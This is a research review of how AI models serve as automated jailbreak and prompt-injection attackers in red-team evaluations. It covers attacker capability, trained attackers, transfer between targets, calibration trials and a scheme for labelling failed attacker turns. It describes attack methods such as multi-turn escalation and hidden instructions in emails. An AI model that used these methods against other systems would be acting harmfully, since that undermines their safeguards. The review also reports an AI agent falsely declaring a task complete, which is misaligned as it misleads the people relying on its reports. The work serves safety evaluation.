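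The judge in R³ rates each reply for risk from 0 to 100, and Novikova and colleagues tested whether a higher rating meant that success was closer. On HarmBench, the rating separated conversations that later succeeded from those that didn't with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the Crescendo tasks, it did no better than guessing. The rating showed whether the target had begun to engage with the request, but differences above that level were nearly uninformative. This may help explain the earlier finding that a better loop judge doesn't raise ASR@25.

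### Frontier models as attackers

The curve ends well below the most capable models of 2026. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested some attackers from that range, although on different tasks. It used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in all nine combinations. The 21 scenarios concern the security of AI agents rather than requests for harmful information. In most, the attacker hides instructions in material the defender has to process, or tries to extract a secret. Each combination played every scenario five times, for 945 "battles" of up to 15 rounds.

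The attackers succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Success also depended on the attacker. Against Opus, the best of the three attackers won 15 of its 105 battles (14%), while the other two together won 10 of 210 (5%). The corresponding rates were 15% and 7% against GPT-5.4, and 23% and 14% against Gemini. Picking the best of three after the fact exaggerates these differences somewhat, and the numbers of successes are small. Still, an evaluator who chose a frontier model arbitrarily as the attacker could easily have reported half the success rate that another would have produced.

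Almost none of this success came in the first round, when the rates were 0%, 0% and 1%. In a separate test on three scenarios, with the same limit of 15 attempts, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while one that could not see them succeeded in none of 36. So the attackers' skill in these tasks lay in learning from failed attempts. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, doesn't test that directly, which is another reason to doubt that it will keep ranking attackers correctly at the top of the range. Success rates were still rising at the 15th round, so the limit lowered the measured rates.

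One number may not be enough to describe a target, because the more robust target differed between scenarios. When the defender had to keep a password secret during a session, the attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 battles against Opus and 3 of 60 against Gemini. When the defender had to assess a scientific paper and the attacker could invoke false authority, they succeeded in none of 60 battles against Opus and 26 of 60 against Gemini. Jain and colleagues noticed this contrast in their first results and repeated both scenarios with more battles, which produced these figures. A single capability gap between attacker and target would rank the targets the same way in both scenarios, so it cannot account for the reversal.

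Jain and colleagues also recommend using a variety of attackers. For each defender, the three attackers together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but in three times as many battles. The extra battles weaken this as evidence for pooling. No two successful inputs had the same wording, so the best attacker might have found even more if it had been run three times as often. Against Opus, it would have found about 45 at its observed rate, compared with 25 for the pool. Pooling is still a sensible precaution when the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which attacker will be best.

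Developers can also train a model specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained such a model and compared it with GPT-5.5 without that training, using the same attack software for both. General exam scores are unlikely to explain much of the difference in their results.

Progress in attackers also complicates comparisons over time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested two Claude models in a first round and added Fable 5.1 some months later. By then the original attacker, an unlocked version of Qwen3-32B, was no longer the strongest available, so the researchers replaced it with an unlocked Qwen3.8-27B. The newer attacker is stronger despite having fewer parameters, so parameter count would have been a misleading guide. The researchers note that, because of this change, their comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 is between pairs of target and attacker. Since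 stronger attackers tend to succeed more often, a lower success rate against the newer target would mean that it is probably sturdier, and by more than the measured difference. If the success rate is higher, the target may be weaker or the attacker may just be better. Running the old attacker against the new target as well would settle this with little extra work.

### The forecast for human attackers

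Panfilov and colleagues forecast from the curve that deployed targets will become easier to break as open models improve, since anyone can download a better attacker. For a target with a capability score of 0.62, the predicted ASR rises from 9% to 31% to 50% as the available attackers' scores rise from 0.40 to 0.62 to 0.72. A robustness figure therefore goes out of date even if the target doesn't change, so it should be published with the attacker's name and the date.

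The other forecast is that human attacks may stop working if targets keep improving while a human red-teamer's capability stays fixed, because the gap between them would grow. Starting from parity, successive doublings of the target's odds on the exam would reduce the ASR from 31% to 12%, then 4%, then about 1%.

This is the study's weakest inference. The attacks imitate human red-teamers, but models carried them out, and a person can't be placed on the MMLU-Pro scale the way a model can. Someone who is bad at chemistry can still be very good at persuading a chatbot. Human capability also isn't fixed, because people share what works, learn over months and use models themselves. A novice with a strong unlocked model is closer to that model's place on the curve than to their own. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* also reports that mediocre jailbreaks succeed, which suggests that persistence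 and shared tricks can replace a good deal of skill.

People can also find attacks that models don't. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that humans may devise new scenarios or classes of attack that its trained attacker never considered, and Jain and colleagues note that human red-teamers can pursue strategies that attacker models have learned to refuse. A 1% success rate over 25 attempts also does not guarantee safety against an attacker who makes thousands. The forecast still gives evaluators a reason to stop relying on human testers alone, because a human team that finds fewer attacks each year may be facing more robust targets or may be falling behind them in capability.

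## Why a capable model can still be a poor attacker

More capable models are more successful attackers on average, but the one an evaluator picks may still refuse to attack or do it badly, even if it has a high exam score. These two problems need different remedies.

### Five attackers against GPT-4o

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, compared five commercial models as attackers. The models are now old, but the reasons some of them failed still apply.

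None of the five attackers was an unlocked model, so an experienced red-teamer wrote a conversation that persuaded a safety-trained model to help with red teaming, and the researchers put it at the start of every attacker's context. In each cycle, the attacker planned an approach, talked to the target for six turns and reviewed the result using a judge's verdict. It had up to ten cycles for each strategy, and failed cycles stayed in its context so that it could learn from them. The target was GPT-4o, and the goals were the first 50 standard behaviours in HarmBench. A success counted only if a second judge, whose verdicts the attacker never saw, confirmed it.

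Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on almost all of the 50 goals. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, never got above 20%. GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did far worse than the two leaders.

Haiku's failure fits the capability curve, and Kritz and colleagues take the difference between Haiku and Sonnet as evidence that capability matters. The failures of GPT-4o and the June Sonnet don't fit the curve, because GPT-4o was one of OpenAI's flagship models at the time and the June Sonnet was only four months older than one of the two best attackers.

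According to the logs, these two models failed for different reasons. GPT-4o was willing to take part but wrote poor attacks. The June Sonnet refused extremely often. The software had a routine for dealing with refusals, but even when the model then agreed to continue, it often refused again in later turns.

In terms of the earlier formula, GPT-4o had a low s and the June Sonnet had a low v, so the June Sonnet's ASR provides almost no evidence of how skilled it was. The October version's success suggests the June version may have been skilled too, but the two could differ in skill as well as willingness. Removing the June Sonnet's refusals might have made it a good attacker. GPT-4o rarely refused, so it needed better instructions, a different method or training.

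GPT-4o may also have failed partly because of the instructions it was given. Kritz and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the best way to explain the task to it. They developed the opening conversation with Sonnet 3.5 and reused it unchanged for the other models, which may have favoured Sonnet, although Gemini did just as well with it. GPT-4o was a poor attacker in this set-up, but it may do better in others.

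### Losing the goal

Kritz and colleagues also varied the length of the conversations from one turn to ten. Gemini did best with three turns and the October Sonnet with six, and both did worse in longer conversations. In the logs, the attackers gradually drifted from the harmful goal into irrelevant conversations with the target. This is a role failure even though the attacker never refuses, so an evaluator who only counts refusals will miss it. Giving every attacker the same number of turns also isn't neutral, since a limit of three would have favoured Gemini.

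*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how an attacker can lack skill. The researchers examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before they trained it as an attacker. After each reply from the target, the model had to decide whether to continue the attack or stop because it had succeeded. It stopped after 35.0% of the target's outright refusals, and it continued after 56.9% of the replies that had fulfilled the request but added a disclaimer.

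The untrained model was also bad at building on progress. When a reply came close to success, the next one was further away in 65.7% of cases and closer in 23.1%. Some of this decline is expected by chance, since a more ordinary reply tends to follow an unusually good one. But the researchers also found that the model got distracted when the target tried to redirect the conversation, and that it often repeated one message almost unchanged.

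Larger models can also misjudge their own progress. Kritz and colleagues at first had the attacker judge its own success, and it reported success too often. An attacker needs to keep to a goal over many turns, recognise success and make use of a partial answer, and MMLU-Pro doesn't measure these skills either.

### Training a model for the role

If these skills are partly separate from general capability, training should be able to improve them without making the model much more capable overall. OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, is the largest test of this idea so far. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the model mainly on prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an email or a web page.

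The method is self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders train against each other at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when a defender carries out the malicious instruction, but earns nothing if it breaks the rules of the scenario, for example by changing material that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

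OpenAI used many different defenders because the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in preliminary runs with only one defender. The full run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of OpenAI's recent production models.

The researchers then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement. Some of this lead came from the software around the model. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack unaided, and did much better when it could test attacks on the target first. GPT-Red, which could also test its attacks, did better still.

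The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence of the effect of training, since GPT-Red started from the same weights. In another test, both models used the same software to try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the rest while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. Most of the difference is likely due to skill, because refusals would probably have hurt GPT-5.5's results on the easier scenarios too. Refusals could still explain part of it, since GPT-5.5 has safety training.

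These results only partly carry over to jailbreaks. To resist a prompt injection, the target has to detect that an instruction comes from someone without the authority to give it, even if the instruction is harmless. Resisting a jailbreak requires detecting that the user's request is harmful. An attacker can be good at faking authority without being good at disguising a harmful request. Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks, since software can check whether an agent leaked a password, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes a judge.

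GPT-Red had some training on jailbreaks, where its reward depended on how close the target's reply came to a maximally harmful answer. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that the model had less training on jailbreaks and on multi-turn attacks. The prompt-injection results are good evidence that training can greatly improve an attacker, but weak evidence of how well GPT-Red would do in a jailbreak test. Outside evaluators can't run that test because OpenAI keeps the model internal.

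OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions). The failure rate is this low partly because GPT-5.6 had trained against this attacker. OpenAI also tested the model on indirect injections, using attacks, datasets and domains that it had kept out of training and chosen to be hard. The model's rate of resisting these ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The two results cover different kinds of attack, so the contrast is only suggestive, but an attacker that helped train a target shouldn't be the only one used to test it.

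### Small trained attackers and the capability curve

Direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from much smaller attackers. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with TRACE, a reinforcement learning method. Before training, the model's ASR@1 averaged 29.0% across three small open targets and three sets of goals. After separate training against each target, it averaged 85.0%. The best method that used GPT-4o to attack or plan averaged 38.4%.

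The same classifier supplied the rewards and the main scores, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's errors. But the average success rate was still 80.7% when GPT-4o judged the replies instead. The model had ordinary safety training before it was trained to attack, so the attack training may have made it more willing as well as more skilled. The success rates don't distinguish between these two effects.

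*SEMA-Auto*, from October 2026, extends this to much stronger targets. Feng and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter attacker separately against four models with strong safety training, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In conversations of at most ten turns, its average ASR@1 on 159 HarmBench goals was 59.6%. The table compares it with Crescendo, using GPT-4o with no attack training as the attacker, and with a version of SEMA-Auto trained only against the small Llama 3.1 8B.

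| Target | Crescendo with GPT-4o | SEMA-Auto trained on Llama 3.1 8B | SEMA-Auto trained on the target | Last column rescored by a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 10.1% | 80.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.4% | 7.5% | 53.5% | 34.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 2.5% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.8% | not reported | 38.4% | 18.9% |

The main scores come from HarmBench's own classifier. With a second judge, based on GPT-4o mini, the average falls by more than half, to 27.5%. Neither judge supplied the rewards during training, so there is no obvious reason to dismiss either result.

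Both averages are far above what the capability curve predicts. If the attacker scores 0.55 on MMLU-Pro and the target 0.80, the gap is about −1.19, and the formula gives an ASR of 5% to 6%, even with 25 attempts. These exam scores are illustrative, but no plausible values would bring the prediction close to the 59.6% achieved in a single attempt.

So exam scores no longer predict success once attackers are trained to attack. This doesn't contradict Panfilov and colleagues' findings, because their attackers were unlocked but not trained to attack. Among attackers with the same training, capability still seems to help. Feng and colleagues trained three attackers, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, against Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on five targets. On the HarmBench goals, their average success rates were 40.1%, 54.0% and 62.5% with the GPT-4o mini judge, and 72.1%, 82.2% and 82.5% with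 HarmBench's classifier. The smallest attacker was a Llama model and the others were Qwen models, so size wasn't the only difference. *MJ* (2026), another study of trained multi-turn attackers, also found that a stronger starting model made a better attacker.

Training an attacker doesn't always work, however. When Feng and colleagues trained one against GPT-6 Astra with TRACE, it reached only 3.8% on HarmBench. An evaluator who had tried only that method could have attributed the low score to a very robust target instead of a failed training run.

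### Does the training transfer?

These attackers may have learned the weaknesses of one target rather than how to attack in general. The skill of the SEMA-Auto attacker trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred to targets with ordinary safety training but not to sturdier ones. It succeeded on 80.5% of goals against GPT-4o and 66.7% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither of which it had seen in training. But in the table above, it did worse than untrained GPT-4o running Crescendo on all three targets for which both figures exist.

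*Not All Turns Matter* trained attackers against different targets and tested each attacker on all three targets. The next table gives ASR@1 averaged over the three sets of goals.

| Attacker trained on | Tested on Qwen2.5 7B | Tested on GPT-OSS-20B | Tested on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 43% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 84% | 87% |

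The attacker trained on Qwen2.5 7B lost more than half its success on the other two models. Training on a more robust target helped, and the paper concludes that training on two such targets produces a more general attacker. The stronger evidence for this is that the attacker trained on two targets succeeded on 96.7% of goals against GPT-4o and 93.1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five attempts per goal. The paper also cites that attacker's 90% success against Qwen2.5 7B, whose model family it had never trained against. This is weaker evidence because Qwen2.5 7B is the easiest of the three targets, and the attackers trained on just one of the other models already reached 87% against it.

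The table also shows that the ranking of the two targets reverses depending on which one the attacker was trained on. With the attacker trained on GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B looks more robust, at 57% versus 80% for GPT-OSS-20B. With the attacker trained on Llama, GPT-OSS-20B looks more robust, at 51% versus 78% for Llama. An evaluator who wants to compare two targets therefore shouldn't use an attacker trained on only one of them.

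Studies disagree about how well attackers transfer to new targets. In *MJ*, attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B were nearly as successful on targets they hadn't seen, and those built on a stronger model transferred better. The choice of new targets may explain much of the disagreement, since SEMA-Auto also transferred well until it was tested on models with much stronger safety training. Variety in training probably matters too. OpenAI found that attackers trained against a fixed defender worked mainly against that defender and were more likely to repeat the same strategies than attackers whose defender was also learning.

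Poor transfer is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to use one trained attacker in every test, but a much smaller one for a worst-case evaluation of a single target. A determined adversary with access to the target could train against it too, so a success by an attacker trained on the target exposes a real weakness. To compare several targets this way, the evaluator has to train an attacker against each with the same effort and check that every training run worked.

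### A short trial with calibration targets

Neither an exam score nor a good record against other models guarantees that an attacker is skilled, so an evaluator can test its skill directly before the main experiment. The test requires two calibration targets, which are models whose weaknesses are already known. One should be weak enough that any competent attacker succeeds on most goals. The other should be strong but breakable, so that most attacks fail but at least one known method succeeds often. A target that nobody has broken would not be useful, because every attacker would get the same score.

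A comparison by Kritz and colleagues shows why both are needed. It covers GPT-4o, which had fairly weak safeguards, and RR, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. The figures are success rates on HarmBench goals.

| Attacker | GPT-4o (weak safeguards) | RR (strong safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 98.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.0% | 32.5% |
| Best algorithmic attack on each target | 88.7% | 83.3% |

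Against GPT-4o, Gemini looks almost as good as human attackers and slightly better than the best algorithm. Against RR, it succeeds less than half as often as the best algorithm, even though RR is a small model and much less capable than Gemini. The figures come from several studies with different procedures, so small differences mean little, but the gap on RR is large. An evaluator who had tested Gemini only against GPT-4o would have expected it to find most of RR's weaknesses.

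If an attacker fails on the weak target, the problem is the attacker, its instructions or the software, and the transcripts should show whether it refused or attacked badly. If it succeeds on the weak target but fails on the strong one, it is willing to attack but not skilled enough for hard targets, and a low ASR in the main experiment will be weak evidence that the target is robust. If it does well on both, a low ASR is better evidence of robustness, though it is still only a lower bound on the target's vulnerability.

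The trial can be small, because an attacker with a true success rate of 90% against the weak target has only about a 1% chance of succeeding on 14 or fewer of 20 goals. Twenty goals are also usually enough to distinguish a 32.5% success rate on the strong target from an 83.3% rate. Distinguishing 32.5% from 51.7% is harder, since even with 50 goals the difference is only about two standard errors. The goals, judge and number of attempts should match those used to measure the known success rates, or the evaluator should rerun the known method under the new conditions.

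The strong calibration target should be as similar as possible to the real target, and the attacker must not have trained on it. The SEMA-Auto attacker trained on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 77.4% of goals against that model and 80.5% against GPT-4o, so it would have passed a trial on those two models. It succeeded on only 2.5% of goals against Claude Haiku 4.5.

A strong target also tests the attacker's persistence. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, half of the successful attacks took at most two turns, while failed attacks on HarmBench goals lasted 7.6 turns on average. An attacker that drifts off the goal or starts refusing after five turns can do very well on a weak target, because most of those conversations end sooner.

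## Checking whether the attacker refused or softened its attacks

Even if a calibration trial shows that an attacker model can write effective attacks, the model may start refusing or softening them partway through the main experiment. Evaluators can't detect this from the attack success rate, so they have to read what the attacker wrote.

### Four reasoning models as attackers

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) compared four attackers that behaved very differently under the same instructions. All four were reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before they reply. Each attacker pursued 70 harmful goals against nine targets in ten-turn conversations. Three judge models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5, and a 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

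| Attacker | Goals with a maximum-harm reply (95% confidence interval) | Mean harm score | Share of replies in which the target refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% (81% to 95%) | 1.85 | 20% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% (77% to 93%) | 2.19 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% (60% to 81%) | 1.70 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% (7% to 23%) | 0.55 | 32% |

The last column divides the refusals by the 6,300 replies that each attacker received. The percentages in the second column match 63, 61, 50 and 9 goals out of 70, so a goal apparently counts if any of the nine targets gave a maximum-harm reply. DeepSeek-R1's 90% is therefore not its success rate against a typical target. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, the four attackers together drew maximum-harm replies on only two goals. Qwen3 tried each goal on the same nine targets as the other attackers but drew maximum-harm replies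 on only 12.86% of the goals.

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute this largely to two role failures. Qwen3 often told the target which questions it was going to ask, or explained its strategy, although its instructions forbade this. The targets could then recognise and block the attack, which fits the high refusal rate in the table. Qwen3 also confused its role with the defender's, trying to prevent a jailbreak and steering the conversation towards safe topics. An evaluator who used only this attacker would have greatly overestimated the targets' resistance.

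A control experiment in the same study suggests an easy way to detect such an attacker. The researchers sent each harmful request directly to the targets, without an attacker. The highest mean harm score for any target was 0.56, about the same as Qwen3's average of 0.55 over whole conversations. The comparison is rough because the conversations include harmless opening turns that lower the average. Still, if an attacker scores barely higher than the direct requests, the evaluator should read its messages before drawing conclusions about the targets.

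DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder problem. They often stopped asking for more once a target had given harmful output. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to go on, citing ethical concerns, and sometimes just summarised what the target had written. Gemini usually thanked the target and asked nothing further. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

The effect of early withdrawal on measured success depends on the scoring. If a goal counts as broken at the first harmful reply, stopping there doesn't lower the attacker's success rate. Hagendorff and colleagues required the maximum score for a success, and they report that Gemini's withdrawal typically kept the score below that. Part of the gap between Gemini's 71% and Grok's 87% may therefore reflect persistence rather than persuasive skill. Gemini withdrew even though the instructions told attackers not to refuse after a success, so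 instructing an attacker to stay in role does not guarantee that it will.

### Open refusals and unusable output

Attacker models' refusal rates can differ greatly between model families. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained each model to play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a given prompt to make it more deceptive. They sampled thousands of these rewrites during training and had another model label the refusals.

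| Model in the attacker's role | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,144 of 4,527 | 25.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 339 of 4,705 | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 of 3,121 | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 of 4,691 | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 of 4,698 | 0.11% |

The table is good evidence that the families differ, but its rates don't apply to off-the-shelf models. Each model was also learning to refuse as a defender, with the same weights, and this may have made it refuse more as an attacker. That would explain why the abliterated Llama model refused 7% of the time, when before training it had given safe replies to only 1.4% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark. The prompts to be rewritten were also a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, and one version of the Llama attacker declined to rephrase a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge.

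Versions of the same model can also differ in whether they refuse. Liu and colleagues compared two Llama training runs that used the same random prompt order. At about step 200, the attacker in one run was refusing requests while the attacker in the other completed all of them. An evaluator therefore needs a refusal count for the exact version in use.

The Qwen2.5 models almost never refused. But in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, Qwen3 235B, from the next generation of the same family, still failed as an attacker, for reasons that mostly wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

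Less capable attackers often produce malformed output instead of refusing. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needed models that could write a whole sequence of attack messages at once. Safety-trained frontier models frequently refused. Weaker models with less safety training didn't refuse, but failed to produce a sequence the software could read. In both cases no attack reaches the target, but the remedies differ, so the log should record which failure occurred.

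### Errors that look like refusals

Software can also record refusals that never took place. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models each carry out 100 simulated break-ins on a server with deliberate security holes. As in a jailbreak test, the model works in a loop, proposing a command and getting the result back from the software, but here the target is a server rather than another model. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem withdrew the figure after auditing the full logs and finding that all 91 refusals recorded in those 42 runs were error messages from an overloaded Anthropic server.

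In the audit, all 91 entries had identical wording, which would be unlikely if they were a model's own refusals. They arrived after half a second on average, while real replies took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds. In one run, Claude carried out four steps of the attack before the error appeared at the fifth, under the same instructions. A search of all 100 logs for typical refusal phrases found none.

The mistake arose because the software recorded almost every failed call to Anthropic as a refusal and did not retry it. The software also ended the run at any refusal after the first two steps, so the errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. As the outage went on, Claude's success rate at one kind of break-in fell from 84% in its first 50 runs to 54% in its last 50. In a jailbreak study, an evaluator who tests one target in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake an outage like this for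 a difference in robustness. Alternating between the targets avoids this problem.

Erdem's logs also contain a real role failure that produced no refusals. A small Qwen coding model declared the job complete too early in 52 of its 100 runs, usually after breaking into one or two of the server's three services.

### Drift in long conversations

An attacker can start well but stop attacking later in the conversation. Owiredu-Ashley saw this while developing the ADVERSA attacker, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to write attacks. In early 30-turn trials, it gradually stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and adopted the target's cooperative tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. Its training data consisted of single attack messages, so it had no examples of long conversations full of polite replies. Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and instructed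 the attacker not to mirror the target.

AI agents also drop their assigned roles outside jailbreak tests. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, most of them in settings such as sales, for cases where an agent abandoned its role and began to mirror its partner. The rate reached 70% for some combinations of model and setting, and was still 32.8% for advanced reasoning models. The failure appeared as conversations grew longer, at seven or more turns per agent. These figures can't be applied directly to attackers, whose role is more openly opposed to their partner's, but they make it likely that a ten-turn attack is long enough for an attacker to drop its role.

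One explanation is that the attacker's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models strayed from their instructions within as few as eight rounds and eventually returned to their default behaviour. A chat model's default is to be a polite assistant, which matches what Owiredu-Ashley saw.

The software may also contribute. *SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes that two models become confused when they receive one shared transcript with fixed speaker labels, because a model may mistake its partner's messages for its own. An evaluator can check for this by reading the attacker's raw input. If the labels are reversed, even a willing and skilled attacker may start playing the defender.

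### Why softening is harder to detect than refusal

Softened attacks are harder to spot in the log than refusals. A refusal contains no attack and usually includes a recognisable phrase. An attacker that softens the goal still sends a fluent message on the right subject, the target replies, and the judge returns a verdict, so the log looks normal.

Suppose the goal is to obtain working instructions for breaking into someone's computer, but the attacker instead asks why such break-ins are illegal. Feng and colleagues use a similar example in *SEMA* to explain intent drift, their term for a conversation moving from the harmful goal to a harmless subject without any refusal. They suggest that a target's mild deflections early on can cause this drift, because the attacker bases its next message on them.

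A harm classifier given only the attacker's messages can't always tell a well-disguised attack from one with a softened goal, so flagging the messages that look harmless would also flag many of the best attacks. *AutoRed* (2025) asked models whether its attack prompts might lead to unsafe output, and the models often classed them as harmless, although the same prompts had high success rates.

Softening is harder to judge in multi-turn attacks. Crescendo is meant to open with an innocuous question, so a harmless first turn may be part of a competent attack. Graders have to read the whole conversation to see whether the attacker ever returned to the goal. Softening is also a matter of degree, so two careful readers could disagree about whether an attacker that asks for an outline is still pursuing a goal that calls for full instructions.

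A more useful test is to imagine that the target fully answered the attacker's most direct request. If that answer would achieve the assigned goal, the request is a valid attack, however innocent it sounds. If not, the attacker softened the goal. This test separates disguise from softening because a disguise changes how the attacker asks, but not the answer required to achieve the goal.

Softening an attack lowers the measured success rate if the judge compares the target's reply with the original goal, but it may raise the rate if the judge checks only whether the target complied.

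Direct measurements of how often attackers soften their goals are hard to find, but two studies come close. Feng and colleagues score each attack in *SEMA* by the target's final reply:

score = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail).

All the terms lie between 0 and 1, and alignment measures how well the reply answers the original goal. A reply with a risk of 0.6 and a detail of 0.9 scores 0.75 if it is fully on target and 0.075 if its alignment is only 0.1. Multiplying by alignment ensures that a detailed answer to the wrong question scores close to zero. But alignment is equally low whether the attacker softens its request or the target deflects a valid one, so an evaluator would have to assess the attacker's message separately to tell which had happened.

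Liu and colleagues use a classifier to check whether each rewritten prompt keeps the character of the original, so that harmful prompts stay harmful and harmless ones stay harmless. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share that passed fell to about 60%. The prompts that failed may include harmless ones that the attacker made harmful, which it had a reason to do because it was rewarded for harmful replies. To measure softening, the researchers would have to report the harmful prompts separately, and even then the classifier might mistake a well-disguised harmful prompt for a softened one.

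### Labelling the attacker's messages

Labelling starts with complete logs. For every turn, the software should keep the attacker's raw output, the message sent to the target, any error code, the response time, the target's reply and the judge's verdict. Any private notes the attacker writes are also worth keeping, because they can show whether it misunderstood its task or declined it.

The evaluator then gives each turn the first label in the next table that fits, reading from the top. A lost turn is one in which the target received no valid attack.

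| Label | How to recognise it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Service error | The provider returned an error code or no text | Retry it, and never count it as a refusal |
| Malformed output | The software could not extract a message | Lost turn |
| Attacker refusal | The attacker declines to write the attack | Lost turn |
| Early withdrawal | The attacker stops asking before it has achieved the goal | This turn and all that remain are lost |
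| Defender's side | The message warns the target or argues against the goal | Lost turn |
| Drift | The conversation has left the goal and doesn't return to it | Lost from the point where it left |
| Softened goal | A complete answer to the attacker's most direct request would not achieve the goal | Lost turn, and any recorded success is doubtful |
| Revealed plan | The message gives away the attacker's strategy or instructions | Valid, but report the number |
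| Valid attack | None of the above | Valid |

A message that reveals the attacker's plan is a borderline case. It still pursues the goal, so it counts towards v, the share of valid attacks, but it lowers s, the chance that a valid attack succeeds. Reporting these messages separately shows readers how much of a low score is due to the attacker revealing its plan.

Software can catch error codes and formatting problems, but lists of refusal phrases are a poor way to detect an attacker's refusals. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces a widely used list from 2023, which researchers compiled to recognise refusals by targets. It includes "Hello!", "never" and "is not", so it would mistake many of an attacker's friendly or persuasive messages for refusals. It would also miss refusals phrased in unusual words.

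A language model can do better if it sees the assigned goal and the whole conversation. It should not see the judge's verdict, because knowing that an attack worked can bias it toward calling the attack valid. Owiredu-Ashley points out that safety training can lead judges to refuse the material or score it too low, and a labelling model with safety training may do the same. The evaluator should count the turns the model declines to label instead of dropping them.

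People then need to check a sample by hand, including turns that the labelling model called valid. Suppose the model labels 1,000 turns and calls 100 of them invalid. The evaluator reads 50 of these and agrees on 40. The evaluator also reads 100 of the 900 turns labelled valid and finds that 8 are invalid. The estimated number of invalid turns is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.08 × 900, or 152. So about 15% of the attacker's turns were invalid, rather than the 10% labelled invalid, and nearly half of the invalid turns had been labelled valid. Checking only the turns labelled invalid would have lowered the estimate from 10% to 8%.

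The sample should cover each target separately, because the attacker may fail more often against one of them. About 60 supposedly valid turns per target is a reasonable minimum, because if a reader finds no errors in 60 randomly chosen turns, the true error rate is probably below 5%. For softened goals, two people should label the same turns independently and publish how often they agreed, since this label depends most on judgement.

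### Bounds for lost turns

An evaluator who knows which turns the attacker lost to refusal or softening still doesn't know what would have happened in them otherwise. The ADVERSA experiment shows how much can depend on a few turns. Owiredu-Ashley had fine-tuned the attacker to avoid GPT-4's refusal rate of about 85%. The attacker targeted Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five goals each, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. These 15 conversations were a pilot for a planned experiment with 6,000, which was too expensive to run.

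The attacker succeeded on 2 of 5 goals against Claude and on 1 of 5 against each of the other two models. Despite its training, it refused three times, all against Gemini. Two refusals came in one conversation and the third in another, and neither conversation ended in a jailbreak. After each refusal, the software sent nothing to Gemini and moved on to the next round.

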